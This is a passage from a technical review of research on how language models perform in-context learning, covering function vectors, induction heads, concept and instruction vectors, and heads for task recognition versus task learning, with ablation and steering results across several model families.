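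The vectors recovered somewhat less on 34 further tasks, 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J they had little effect on four tasks: giving synonyms, classifying sentiment, lower-casing a first letter, and naming an athlete's sport.

Function vectors also work in sentences that look nothing like a list of demonstrations. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to GPT-J at the end of a sentence and at each token generated afterwards, then checked whether the correct antonym appeared within five tokens. The vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2% after 'The word "x", means'. It raised the share from 2.4% to 52.7% after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", even though a synonym would correctly complete that sentence. So the vector does more than complete a familiar prompt format.

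The demonstrations paired only single words, but with the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes continued in French after translating a word. For example, after giving "lien" for "link", it wrote the rest of its sentence in French. A general tendency to produce French would explain this better than a mapping fitted to word pairs. However, the vector was still being added at every new token, which weakens this evidence.

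It is also unclear how well the effect generalizes across models. Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 word-pair tasks, trying each layer as the insertion point. Results for both function vectors and task vectors varied widely. Across the steering methods they studied, several families showed no improvement or got worse, even after extensive tuning. The success of function vectors in GPT-J and Llama 2 is therefore not evidence that every transformer uses them in the same way.

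### Rebuilding the vector from its words

Todd and colleagues also decoded function vectors into tokens, as Hendel and colleagues did with hidden states. In GPT-J, the top tokens for the capitals vector are cities such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and those for the past-tense vector are verbs such as "received" and "changed". The top tokens for the antonym vector include "lesser" and "negate", and those for the English-to-French vector are mostly nonsense.

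One possible explanation is that the vector simply makes a set of answer words more likely. Todd and colleagues tested this by building a second vector with the same top words. Let $D(v)$ be the distribution over tokens obtained by decoding $v$, and let $Q_{tk}$ be the distribution for $v_t$ restricted to its top $k$ tokens. They searched for the vector whose decoding best matches that distribution, as measured by the cross-entropy, CE:

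$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_v \text{CE}\big(Q_{tk}, D(v)\big)$$

They then added the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J:

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
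| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The constructed vectors matched the function vector's top 100 tokens almost perfectly, but accuracy fell sharply on most tasks. The exception was country capitals, where a vector built to favour the right kind of answer did fairly well. For most tasks, then, the top tokens do not explain why the function vector works.

The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but its hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions, so a vector that exactly reproduced every token's probability would be nearly identical to the original. Good accuracy in that column therefore doesn't show that the vector represents words. The remaining gaps could come from small errors in the match or from a difference in the vectors' lengths, which the model's final normalisation removes before decoding.

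Two of the four GPT-J failures above also support the same conclusion. The sentiment vector decodes to "positive" and "negative", and the athlete vector to "basketball", "football" and other sports. These words are possible answers to the two tasks, yet neither vector improved accuracy much.

A more direct check measures which words become more likely after the vector has passed through the later layers. With the query "Syria", the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 but that of "London", one of the top words decoded from the vector, by only 2.2. The later layers evidently combine the vector with the query. This can happen even when the final answer is wrong. For "wolf", the English-to-French vector made "lou", the start of "loup", much more likely.

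*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extended the check to six models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Some vectors that induced a task with over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. Nadaf's vectors are differences between average hidden states with and without demonstrations, not sums of head outputs, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, the result suggests that the readable words in GPT-J's vectors are a poor guide to how such vectors work in general.

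### Adding and subtracting tasks

Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues extracted a function vector for each of these tasks and combined them:

$$v^*_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

If "which item" and "what to do with it" are separate parts of the vector, the subtraction should leave "last" and "capital", and the model should answer "Paris". GPT-J's accuracy on these queries was 0.60 with the combined vector, 0.15 with the vector extracted directly from last-capital demonstrations, and 0.32 with the demonstrations themselves. These scores count all queries, including ones the model got wrong in context.

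The result for capitals in GPT-J is unusually good, as a sample from the three models shows. Each cell gives accuracy in context, then with the extracted vector, then with the sum:

| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Capitalised first letter | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
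| English to French | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |

Adding function vectors can compose tasks, but not reliably. The sums never did well on translation, and for capitals the 13-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern from GPT-J.

Even so, the 0.60 shows that GPT-J's later layers, given a suitable vector, can find the last country and name its capital more often than the model's in-context score suggests. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in forming such a vector from the demonstrations.

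The sums are also evidence against the simplest form of the stored-task reading, in which each vector is an arbitrary label for a stored task. Adding and subtracting three arbitrary labels should give a meaningless result, but the sum sometimes selects a sensible combination. Labels with more structure could explain this, with one part specifying which item to choose and another how to transform it. Both parts could still refer to stored procedures, so the result is not evidence that the model inferred a new mapping.

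### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Adding a function vector tests only sufficiency. Testing whether the heads behind it are necessary requires disabling them while the demonstrations are present. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled these heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the effect with that of disabling induction heads, which many researchers had regarded as the main mechanism of in-context learning.

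They scored every head for both roles. The function-vector score is the average effect on shuffled prompts, as above. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly the head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each type with those heads' average outputs across tasks, and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring.

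Disabling function-vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads, though both hurt. But heads' function-vector and induction scores are correlated, so when Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads, they might also have disabled some function-vector heads. The top 2% of heads by each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others, but function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads. Todd and colleagues had already noticed that three of their ten GPT-J heads behave like induction heads on random tokens.

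So they repeated the test, disabling induction heads except those also in the top 2% of function-vector heads, and separately disabling function-vector heads except those also in the top 2% of induction heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

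Part of this difference comes from how the heads were chosen. Function-vector heads are scored by how much they improve answers on tasks with demonstrations, while induction heads are scored by their attention pattern on random tokens, so the first group should matter more for accuracy on tasks with demonstrations, even new ones. Replacing a head's output with an average also removes information about the particular query as well as the task. The test therefore shows that function-vector heads are important in few-shot prompts, but not that they contribute only the constant vector built from them.

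Yin and Steinhardt also explain why earlier work had favoured induction heads. Some of that work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads hurt this measure more than disabling function-vector heads did. Making good use of a long text is evidently a different ability from following demonstrations.

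Heads can also have opposing effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks where a hidden rule assigns A or B to pairs of digits. Some heads that responded to the labels supported the correct answer, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one of the two rule families, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

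Wang selected heads by a different method, and Todd and colleagues' ranking favours heads with positive effects, so their function vectors probably leave out most of the suppressors. But the result still shows that group ablations can mislead, because a group of heads can have almost no net effect when the large effects of individual heads cancel out.

#### How the heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head had first been a function-vector head. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports a related change in OLMo-2-7B, where the contribution of heads that favour copied answers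 peaked after 9 billion training tokens and had nearly vanished by 336 billion.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training that later fall. They prefer the explanation that these heads learn induction first because it is easier, then replace it with a better mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The alternative is that the heads keep doing both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. If so, heads with low induction scores should matter less, but the ablations showed that they still matter a great deal. Neither explanation has been tested directly, for example by suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

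In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablations in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, using models with up to 3 billion parameters, including two less common designs, grown and looped models. A grown model starts training with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them, while a looped model applies the same block of layers more than once in each forward pass. For the main comparison, they trained three 3-billion-parameter models, one grown, one looped and one ordinary, on the same 100 billion tokens.

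With the same exclusion rule, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models. But when Kapl and colleagues disabled larger numbers of induction heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Through layer copying, the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from just four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how the model acquired its depth, but with only one training run per model, the size of the difference between models is uncertain.

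### A function reference or a set of parameters

Todd and colleagues found vectors similar to those of Hendel and colleagues, but the two groups describe them differently. Todd and colleagues compare theirs to a function reference in programming, a value that lets a program call a procedure defined elsewhere. The vector triggers a procedure in the model rather than carrying out the task itself. Hendel and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that compresses the demonstrations into the parameters of a function. The first description is close to the stored-task reading, and the second suggests the new-mapping reading, though Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

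For their interpretation, Todd and colleagues rely partly on an argument about antonyms. Suppose the vector were a fixed step $v$ from one word's embedding to another's. Then "big" plus $v$ would have to give "small", and "small" plus $v$ would have to give "big":

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

If the same fixed step led from a word to its antonym and back, the step would have to be zero and the two words identical. Yet one antonym vector works in both directions. The same argument applies to cycles such as the days of the week, where a "next item" vector led GPT-J from Sunday to Monday.

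They also found that function vectors lose nearly all their effect when added in roughly the last third of the model's layers. A vector that directly raised the scores of answer words should still work there, so a function vector seems to need later layers to act on it.

Both arguments are good evidence against a simple shift between word meanings, but they aren't evidence for a reference over parameters. Parameters would also be useless if they arrived after the layers that use them, and a function with adjustable parameters can easily be cyclic.

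Nadaf's results bear more directly on the choice. Across tasks, the accuracy that a vector produced was strongly correlated with the model's accuracy without demonstrations or a vector ($r$ = 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. This fits the view that a vector is a reference, since a reference can only call a procedure that exists. The prompts in that study named the task, with phrases such as "The opposite of X is", so the zero-shot scores are a reasonable measure of existing ability. But the correlation would also appear if some tasks were harder for the later layers to carry out, whatever the vector contained.

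Together with the sentences that continued in French, this slightly supports Todd and colleagues' description, provided that references can have parts that combine, as the sums suggest. The support is only slight because all of these tasks were familiar, and a vector should induce familiar tasks under either reading.

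## Checking what the vector contains: the mapping, the set of answers or the prompt format

Ten antonym demonstrations share more than the relation "opposite". They also have the same layout, every answer is a single English word, and no sentence names the task. A vector built from these prompts could encode any of these features, and a patch could succeed because of several at once. Before calling the vector a representation of the task, it makes sense to change the format while keeping the task, replace the demonstrations with an instruction, and separate the set of possible answers from the choice among them.

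### Changing the format

If a function vector represents "antonym", a vector extracted from multiple-choice antonym questions should also make the model give antonyms in a plain list of word pairs. If the vector failed there, or made the model answer in multiple-choice format, that would be evidence against this description.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran this check on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They took seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, and wrote each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. An open-ended prompt has five demonstrations, such as "resistant" with the reply "susceptible". A multiple-choice prompt has three demonstrations, each with four options and a letter as the reply. For example, the right reply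 to "unveil" is "(d)" when option (d) is "conceal". They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in all.

They built two kinds of vector, both by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads. For function vectors they chose heads by average indirect effect, much as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged it over all three formats. For what they call concept vectors, they chose heads by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

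1. Record one head's output at the last token of each of the 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts. It is 1 when two outputs point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal.
3. Make a second table of the same size, with a 1 wherever the two prompts share a relation, whatever their formats, and a 0 elsewhere.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables. This is the head's score.

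A head scores high if its output for a French antonym prompt is closer to its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output for a French plural prompt. The score doesn't measure whether the head affects the model's answer.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format. Those from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and more weakly by format, with a mean similarity of 0.55. The two selection rules also picked different heads. Their top five shared no heads in any of the four models, and their top 20 shared at most four. The separation isn't complete. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 sets shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

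#### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Near-orthogonal vectors sound as if they have nothing in common, but a small example shows that they can share the whole representation of a relation. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a relation part with length 1 and a format part with length 3, and that all the different parts are orthogonal to each other. Each vector then has squared length $1 + 9 = 10$, and the cosine similarities are

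$$\cos(\text{same format, different relation}) = \frac{9}{10} = 0.90, \qquad \cos(\text{same relation, different format}) = \frac{1}{10} = 0.10$$

The vectors cluster by prompt format and look almost orthogonal across formats, but their antonym component is identical in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector, taken over all the relations, would reveal this shared component.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that if the function vectors held a shared, linearly readable concept, cosine similarity would detect it. In the example it barely does, because the format part is three times as long. *From Stories to Features* (2026) provides some evidence that real vectors have this structure. It extracted a different kind of concept vector for 1,036 pairs of concepts and compared prompt formats. Changing the format moved most of the vectors in similar ways. Ten directions accounted for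 71 to 75% of the movement, compared with less than 0.3% if the movement had been random. This has not yet been tested for function vectors, but the possibility makes raw cosine similarity a poor way to decide whether two vectors represent the same task.

#### Steering with vectors from the wrong format

The vectors' effect on the model's output is better evidence. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without intervention, models tend to continue translating. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured which words became more likely.

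For the query "salty" after antonym and translation pairs, Llama 3.1 70B originally gave 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest increases, in percentage points, after adding antonym vectors from different formats:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
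| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The French function vector made the model give the antonym in French ("su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*). The multiple-choice vector made it open a bracket, as if to choose an option. The concept vector favoured "sweet" in every case.

This example is a single query, with each vector used at its best layer. Across all the relations, the pattern was similar but less consistent. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched and often lost it when they didn't, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 in this model, which may exaggerate the format effects because it also multiplies the format part of the vector. Even so, a vector that makes a model open a bracket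 in a list of word pairs clearly contains more than the antonym relation.

The language effect is also not very specific to one language. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The vectors seem to carry something like "answer in the foreign language", with the rest of the prompt determining which language.

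Concept vectors pass the format check, but they had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, where function vectors work well. Task vectors were interesting because they could induce a task in a prompt that gives no sign of it, so this result is a reason to doubt that concept vectors are the real task representations. The mixed prompts above already contain three antonym pairs, so a concept vector may only strengthen a relation that the model has already picked up. Consistent with this, when prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation, concept vectors from English antonyms made the model favour Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" for "vivo", so the vector contributed the relation while the prompt determined the language.

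Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which apply it. Or they might form a backup circuit that the model hardly uses on ordinary prompts. The two groups of heads sit in similar layers, which is slight evidence against the first explanation, but there is no direct evidence for either.

#### What still transfers between formats

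Another of their experiments is kinder to function vectors. They corrupted a prompt by replacing the inputs of its demonstrations with unrelated words, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts in a different format. If function-vector heads carried only format-specific information, this should not help. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best head's average effect on the probability of the correct answer was as follows:

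| Intact prompts | Corrupted prompts | Largest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 |
| English | French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

A head's output from multiple-choice prompts can therefore restore much of the task in an open-ended prompt, despite the low cosine similarity. The receiving prompt keeps its own layout and original replies, so the head doesn't have to supply the format. In all six combinations, none of the five most effective heads was among the top five concept-vector heads.

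Hardly anything transferred into multiple-choice prompts. This may be because multiple choice is a different task, in which the model has to compare options and output a letter, so a function from "unveil" to "conceal" isn't enough. Opiełka and colleagues tried having the model reply with the word instead of a letter, and the function vectors still grouped by format. But picking an antonym from four words is still a different operation from thinking of one. Under the new-mapping reading, the two formats should have different parameters. The stored-task reading could also explain the difference, if the model stores a separate entry for each format or a single entry that the format modifies.

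Smaller changes of format seem to matter much less. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, some in plain sentences and some in code-like notation such as "antonym(X) =", and used vectors from one template in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 whether or not the templates matched. The largest drop was for English to Spanish, from 0.83 with matching templates to 0.66 with different ones. Vectors transferred as well between styles of template, such as questions and code-like notation, as within a style. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity of two vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variance in whether one would work in the other's template.

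Nadaf's result supports the point about cosines, but it comes from an easier test. Every template names the task, so the receiving prompt supplies some of the information the vector is supposed to contribute, and every template requires the same kind of reply. Together, the two studies suggest that a function vector still works when the prompt is reworded, but that it also encodes the type of response. An antonym vector, for example, would be more accurately described as "give an antonym as a free-standing English word" than as "antonym".

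### Replacing the demonstrations with an instruction

A prompt can specify a task by example or by description, as in "Create an opposing term". If a model stores one entry per task and the function vector is the index to that entry, both kinds of prompt should produce the same vector, or at least interchangeable ones. It would count against this if the two vectors came from different attention heads and each added something the other lacked.

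Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the function-vector method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They had a large Llama model write instructions for 50 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used, and kept the five instructions that worked best for each task. They replaced the prompts with shuffled labels with three kinds of uninformative prompt that were similar to the instructions in length and probability: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks.

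Adding an extracted instruction vector to a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the 20 most effective heads for instructions were not among the 20 most effective for demonstrations. The two sets shared seven heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B (base and instruction-tuned) and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Random sets would share less than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap.

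This is not because one kind of prompt worked badly. The instruction-tuned 8B model averaged 84.6% with ten demonstrations and 85.1% with the five best instructions, compared with 7.7% when it had neither. Its heads had these average causal effects:

| Heads selected with | Effect in demonstration prompts | Effect in instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

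Each set of heads works best with the kind of prompt that Davidson and colleagues used to select it. Its effect in the other kind is still hundreds of times larger than that of a typical head, and instruction heads have a larger effect in demonstration prompts than demonstration heads have in instruction prompts. When the researchers combined either set with average outputs from the other kind of prompt, accuracy fell, but usually by less for instruction heads with outputs from demonstration prompts.

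Part of the difference between the sets may come from the uninformative prompts. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the range of answers, but a passage from Wikipedia shows neither, so an instruction head can score well just by conveying that the answer should be a city. The two procedures therefore measure different things. A fairer comparison would use the same uninformative prompt for both.

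Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues also added the same vector twice as a control. In some models this worked about as well as adding both, so some of the gain comes from intervening more strongly rather than from combining different information. Adding the same vector twice worked less well when they chose the best layers, or when they tested each vector in the setting it had not come from, so the two vectors probably do complement each other to some extent, though it is unclear how much.

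#### One procedure with several ways to call it

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest catalogue of tasks, in which every prompt for a task produces the same code. They don't rule out a single stored procedure for each task, because two different vectors can trigger the same later computation. Comparing heads shows which components write the vector, but not what the later layers do with it.

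Limited evidence suggests that the later computation is shared. Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models. Accuracy in three of the base models rose nearly to the level that the vectors produced in the tuned models, but it barely changed or fell slightly in the Llama 3.2 models. The three base models could evidently do the tasks once they had a suitable vector, which suggests that tuning mainly helped the models form the vector from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a common representation, although they didn't find one using function vectors.

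Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* and found a representation common to instructions and demonstrations. They decoded the output of each attention head into words and kept the heads whose words describe the task. For capitals, the output of one head in Llama 3.1 8B decodes to "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and capitals. For antonyms, the output of another decodes to "opposite" and "reverse". Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these "lexical task heads".

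The researchers also averaged the heads' outputs over each kind of prompt, scaled up the averages and inserted them into zero-shot prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever kind of prompt the averages came from. The heads recovered 10 to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism, and a small part for some tasks.

Ambiguous demonstrations gave results that fit the stored-task reading well, as one would expect if demonstrations act as evidence for one known relation over another. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended relation is product to maker, but the second pair also fits product to country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". In prompts like this, fewer heads had outputs that described the intended task, those outputs were weaker, and the heads for the competing task became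 more active.

The 73% is compatible with the figures from Davidson and colleagues because the selection rules favour different heads. A rule that keeps heads with task-related words will tend to find outputs that mean the same thing in both prompts. The threshold was also lenient, requiring only one of the top ten words to match in at least 10% of prompts. The word "task" is a bigger problem, because "cities" describes the kind of answer but not the relation between Japan and Tokyo. As a control, Yang, Li and colleagues inserted outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, and these did not help. But currencies and capitals differ in both their answers and their mappings, so the control doesn't show whether the heads carry the mapping or the set of answers.

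### Separating the set of answers from the mapping

Suppose a vector makes colour words more likely after "Corn →" and does nothing else. The model may well answer "Yellow", because the rest of the network already associates corn with yellow more than with purple. The patch would then succeed even though the vector doesn't represent the relation between a food and its colour. To count as a representation of the mapping, a vector has to affect which of the possible answers the model chooses, not just move probability onto them from other words.

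Yang, Cho and Inoue devised a way to measure the two effects separately in each attention head. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and seven classification datasets, in which the model sees eight demonstrations and then labels a sentence, for example as "positive" or "negative". They use "task recognition" for identifying the set of labels and "task learning" for choosing the right one. They define the task subspace as the space spanned by the labels' output vectors, which the model uses to compute each label's logit.

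#### The two head scores

Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $\mathbb{Y}$ the set of labels, $y^*$ the correct one, and $w_y$ the output vector of label $y$. Let $P_{\mathbb{Y}}$ be the projection onto the task subspace. The recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in this subspace:

$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a \rVert_2$$

The learning score measures how far that part points towards the correct label and away from the others:

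$$\text{TL}(a) = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathbb{Y}|-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^*} a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a \rVert_2}$$

A simpler method measures how much each head raises the logit of the correct label, but it can't distinguish heads that favor the correct label from heads that raise every label. When Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the supposed learning heads that this method found, the model did not fall back to guessing among the labels, although it should have if those heads only favored the correct one.

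In an invented three-dimensional example of how the scores behave, "positive" has the output vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is the correct answer.

| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0) | 5.66 | 0 |
| (−4, −4, 0) | 5.66 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 4) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The first head raises both labels equally, which is pure recognition in this sense. The second lowers both equally and gets the same score, because the score is a length and doesn't depend on sign. The last head widens the gap between the labels by only 1, compared with 2 for the head above it, but it has the highest learning score because dividing by the recognition score removes the size of the effect. The scores are useful for picking candidate heads, but only interventions can show what those heads do.

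The heads that the recognition score finds are not specific to the exact labels, however. Yang, Cho and Inoue identified recognition heads with the labels "positive" and "negative", then changed the labels to "favourable" and "unfavourable". In five of six models, removing these heads still did more damage than removing heads chosen by the simpler method. The output vectors of related words lie close to a common subspace, so a head that writes into that subspace also supports the synonyms.

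#### Removing each kind of head

They removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 in Llama 3 8B, and measured accuracy and the share of answers that were any of the labels in the prompt. Removing recognition heads cut that share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Removing learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%. The model still gave labels but was much worse at choosing between them. Random guessing among the labels would give an average accuracy of about 40% over these datasets.

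The first result partly follows from the method, because heads that write strongly in the direction of the labels are likely to be the ones that make labels probable. Removing the learning heads gave a more informative result. Most answers were still in the set, which shows that a model can lose much of its ability to choose the right label and still identify the set of labels.

Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlap considerably. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attend mainly to the query. Recognition therefore seems to be a fairly general process of collecting the labels in the prompt. Consistent with this, recognition heads were similar across datasets, while learning heads varied much more. In the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found with one sentiment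 dataset reduced accuracy to nearly zero on three other datasets, two of which asked whether one statement follows from another.

#### Scrambled text, new labels and flipped labels

If learning heads and recognition heads do separate jobs, a prompt that makes one job impossible should make the corresponding heads irrelevant. Yang, Cho and Inoue first scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, turning "I like it" into "tkl iieI", and kept the labels. Removing learning heads then made little difference, because the texts no longer supported any mapping, while removing recognition heads hurt performance as much as before.

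Next they kept the texts and replaced the labels with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". Removing the recognition heads found with the original labels now had little effect, while removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that the two groups are separable. However, recognition heads found with "positive" and "negative" matter for "true" and "false" but hardly at all for 0 and 1, so the process of collecting labels may be less general than the comparison between datasets suggests. The model may use other heads for digits.

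The digit labels also show that learning heads contribute something beyond the ordinary meaning of "positive". A model can't know that 1 stands for a favourable review without using the demonstrations, although 1 is a common label for positive. The heads might supply that pairing themselves, or they might supply the query's sentiment, which other components then pair with a digit.

A third experiment points towards the second possibility. When the labels were flipped, so that good reviews were labelled "negative", removing the "task learning" heads raised accuracy. Yang, Cho and Inoue explain that these heads capture the original mapping, which is wrong once the labels are flipped. If so, the heads were applying what the model learned in training even though the prompt contradicted it, which is more like stored knowledge than a newly inferred function. The heads also attend to the query and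 not to the demonstration labels, which fits this reading.

#### Which heads make a good vector

To test sufficiency, Yang, Cho and Inoue built a function vector from each kind of head, averaging over 50 prompts, and added it halfway through the model in zero-shot prompts. On the classification datasets, recognition vectors restored accuracy to about its level with demonstrations, while learning vectors helped much less. In the two Qwen models, however, both worked equally well. These models already did better than the others without demonstrations, so help with the labels may have mattered less.

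Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that zero-shot prompts fail mainly because the model does not know the labels. That is very plausible for classification, since nothing in "I like this movie. Sentiment:" indicates that the answer should be "positive" and not "good" or "happy". But the comparison is tilted against learning heads, because averaging removes most of what they do. Suppose a head adds $d$ when the review is positive and $-d$ when it is negative. Over a balanced set of prompts, its average is

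$$\tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}(-d) = 0$$

The choice between labels depends on the query, so a fixed vector can't make it by adding directly to the labels' logits. The vector would have to change how later layers process the query. Support for the whole label set is the same for every query, so averaging preserves it. The weakness of learning vectors therefore doesn't show that the mapping matters little in classification.

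The result reversed when the model had to write text. The model was given prompts such as "Write a positive review for a movie", and another language model rated its reviews from 0 to 10. Reviews written with learning vectors were rated higher than those written with recognition vectors or vectors from random heads. In Yi-34B, steering lowered the average rating compared with using no vector. A second test with human-written book reviews and a wider range of sentiments, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic", also favoured learning vectors.

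Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that the mapping matters more in open-ended writing, which has no fixed set of labels to recognise. In their movie-review test, though, at least part of the improvement seems to have come from the model identifying that it should write a review, which most people would call recognising the task. The learning vector is again an average, here over 50 prompts. The dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so unless those prompts were lopsided, averaging should remove most of the difference in sentiment and keep what the prompts share. One unsteered output was a list of questions beginning "What is the purpose of this review?", while the output with a learning vector began "The movie was very entertaining." The evaluator's first criterion was whether the text was a movie review at all.

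#### Why restoring the answer set does not show retrieval

Despite their name, task recognition vectors do not by themselves support the stored-task reading. Recognition in the narrower sense requires only that the labels become more likely than other words, and a model can achieve that by copying the labels from the demonstrations, without identifying any known mapping.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top learning heads are at layer 17 on average and the top recognition heads at layer 26. This order would be strange if recognition meant finding the right procedure, because the procedure would already have chosen an answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue explain the order in terms of logits. The correct label gains an advantage over the wrong labels after only a few layers, but the labels as a group overtake unrelated words much later. On this account, recognition is a late step that shifts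 the output to the right vocabulary.

When a recognition vector restores accuracy on sentiment, the mapping from reviews to labels comes from the weights, but the vector may not have selected it. The vector may only have excluded words that aren't labels, leaving the model's ordinary associations to favour "positive". The same could be true of country capitals, the one task on which Todd and colleagues' vectors rebuilt from top words did fairly well. Success on either task doesn't show that the vector indexed a stored mapping or that it held a new one.

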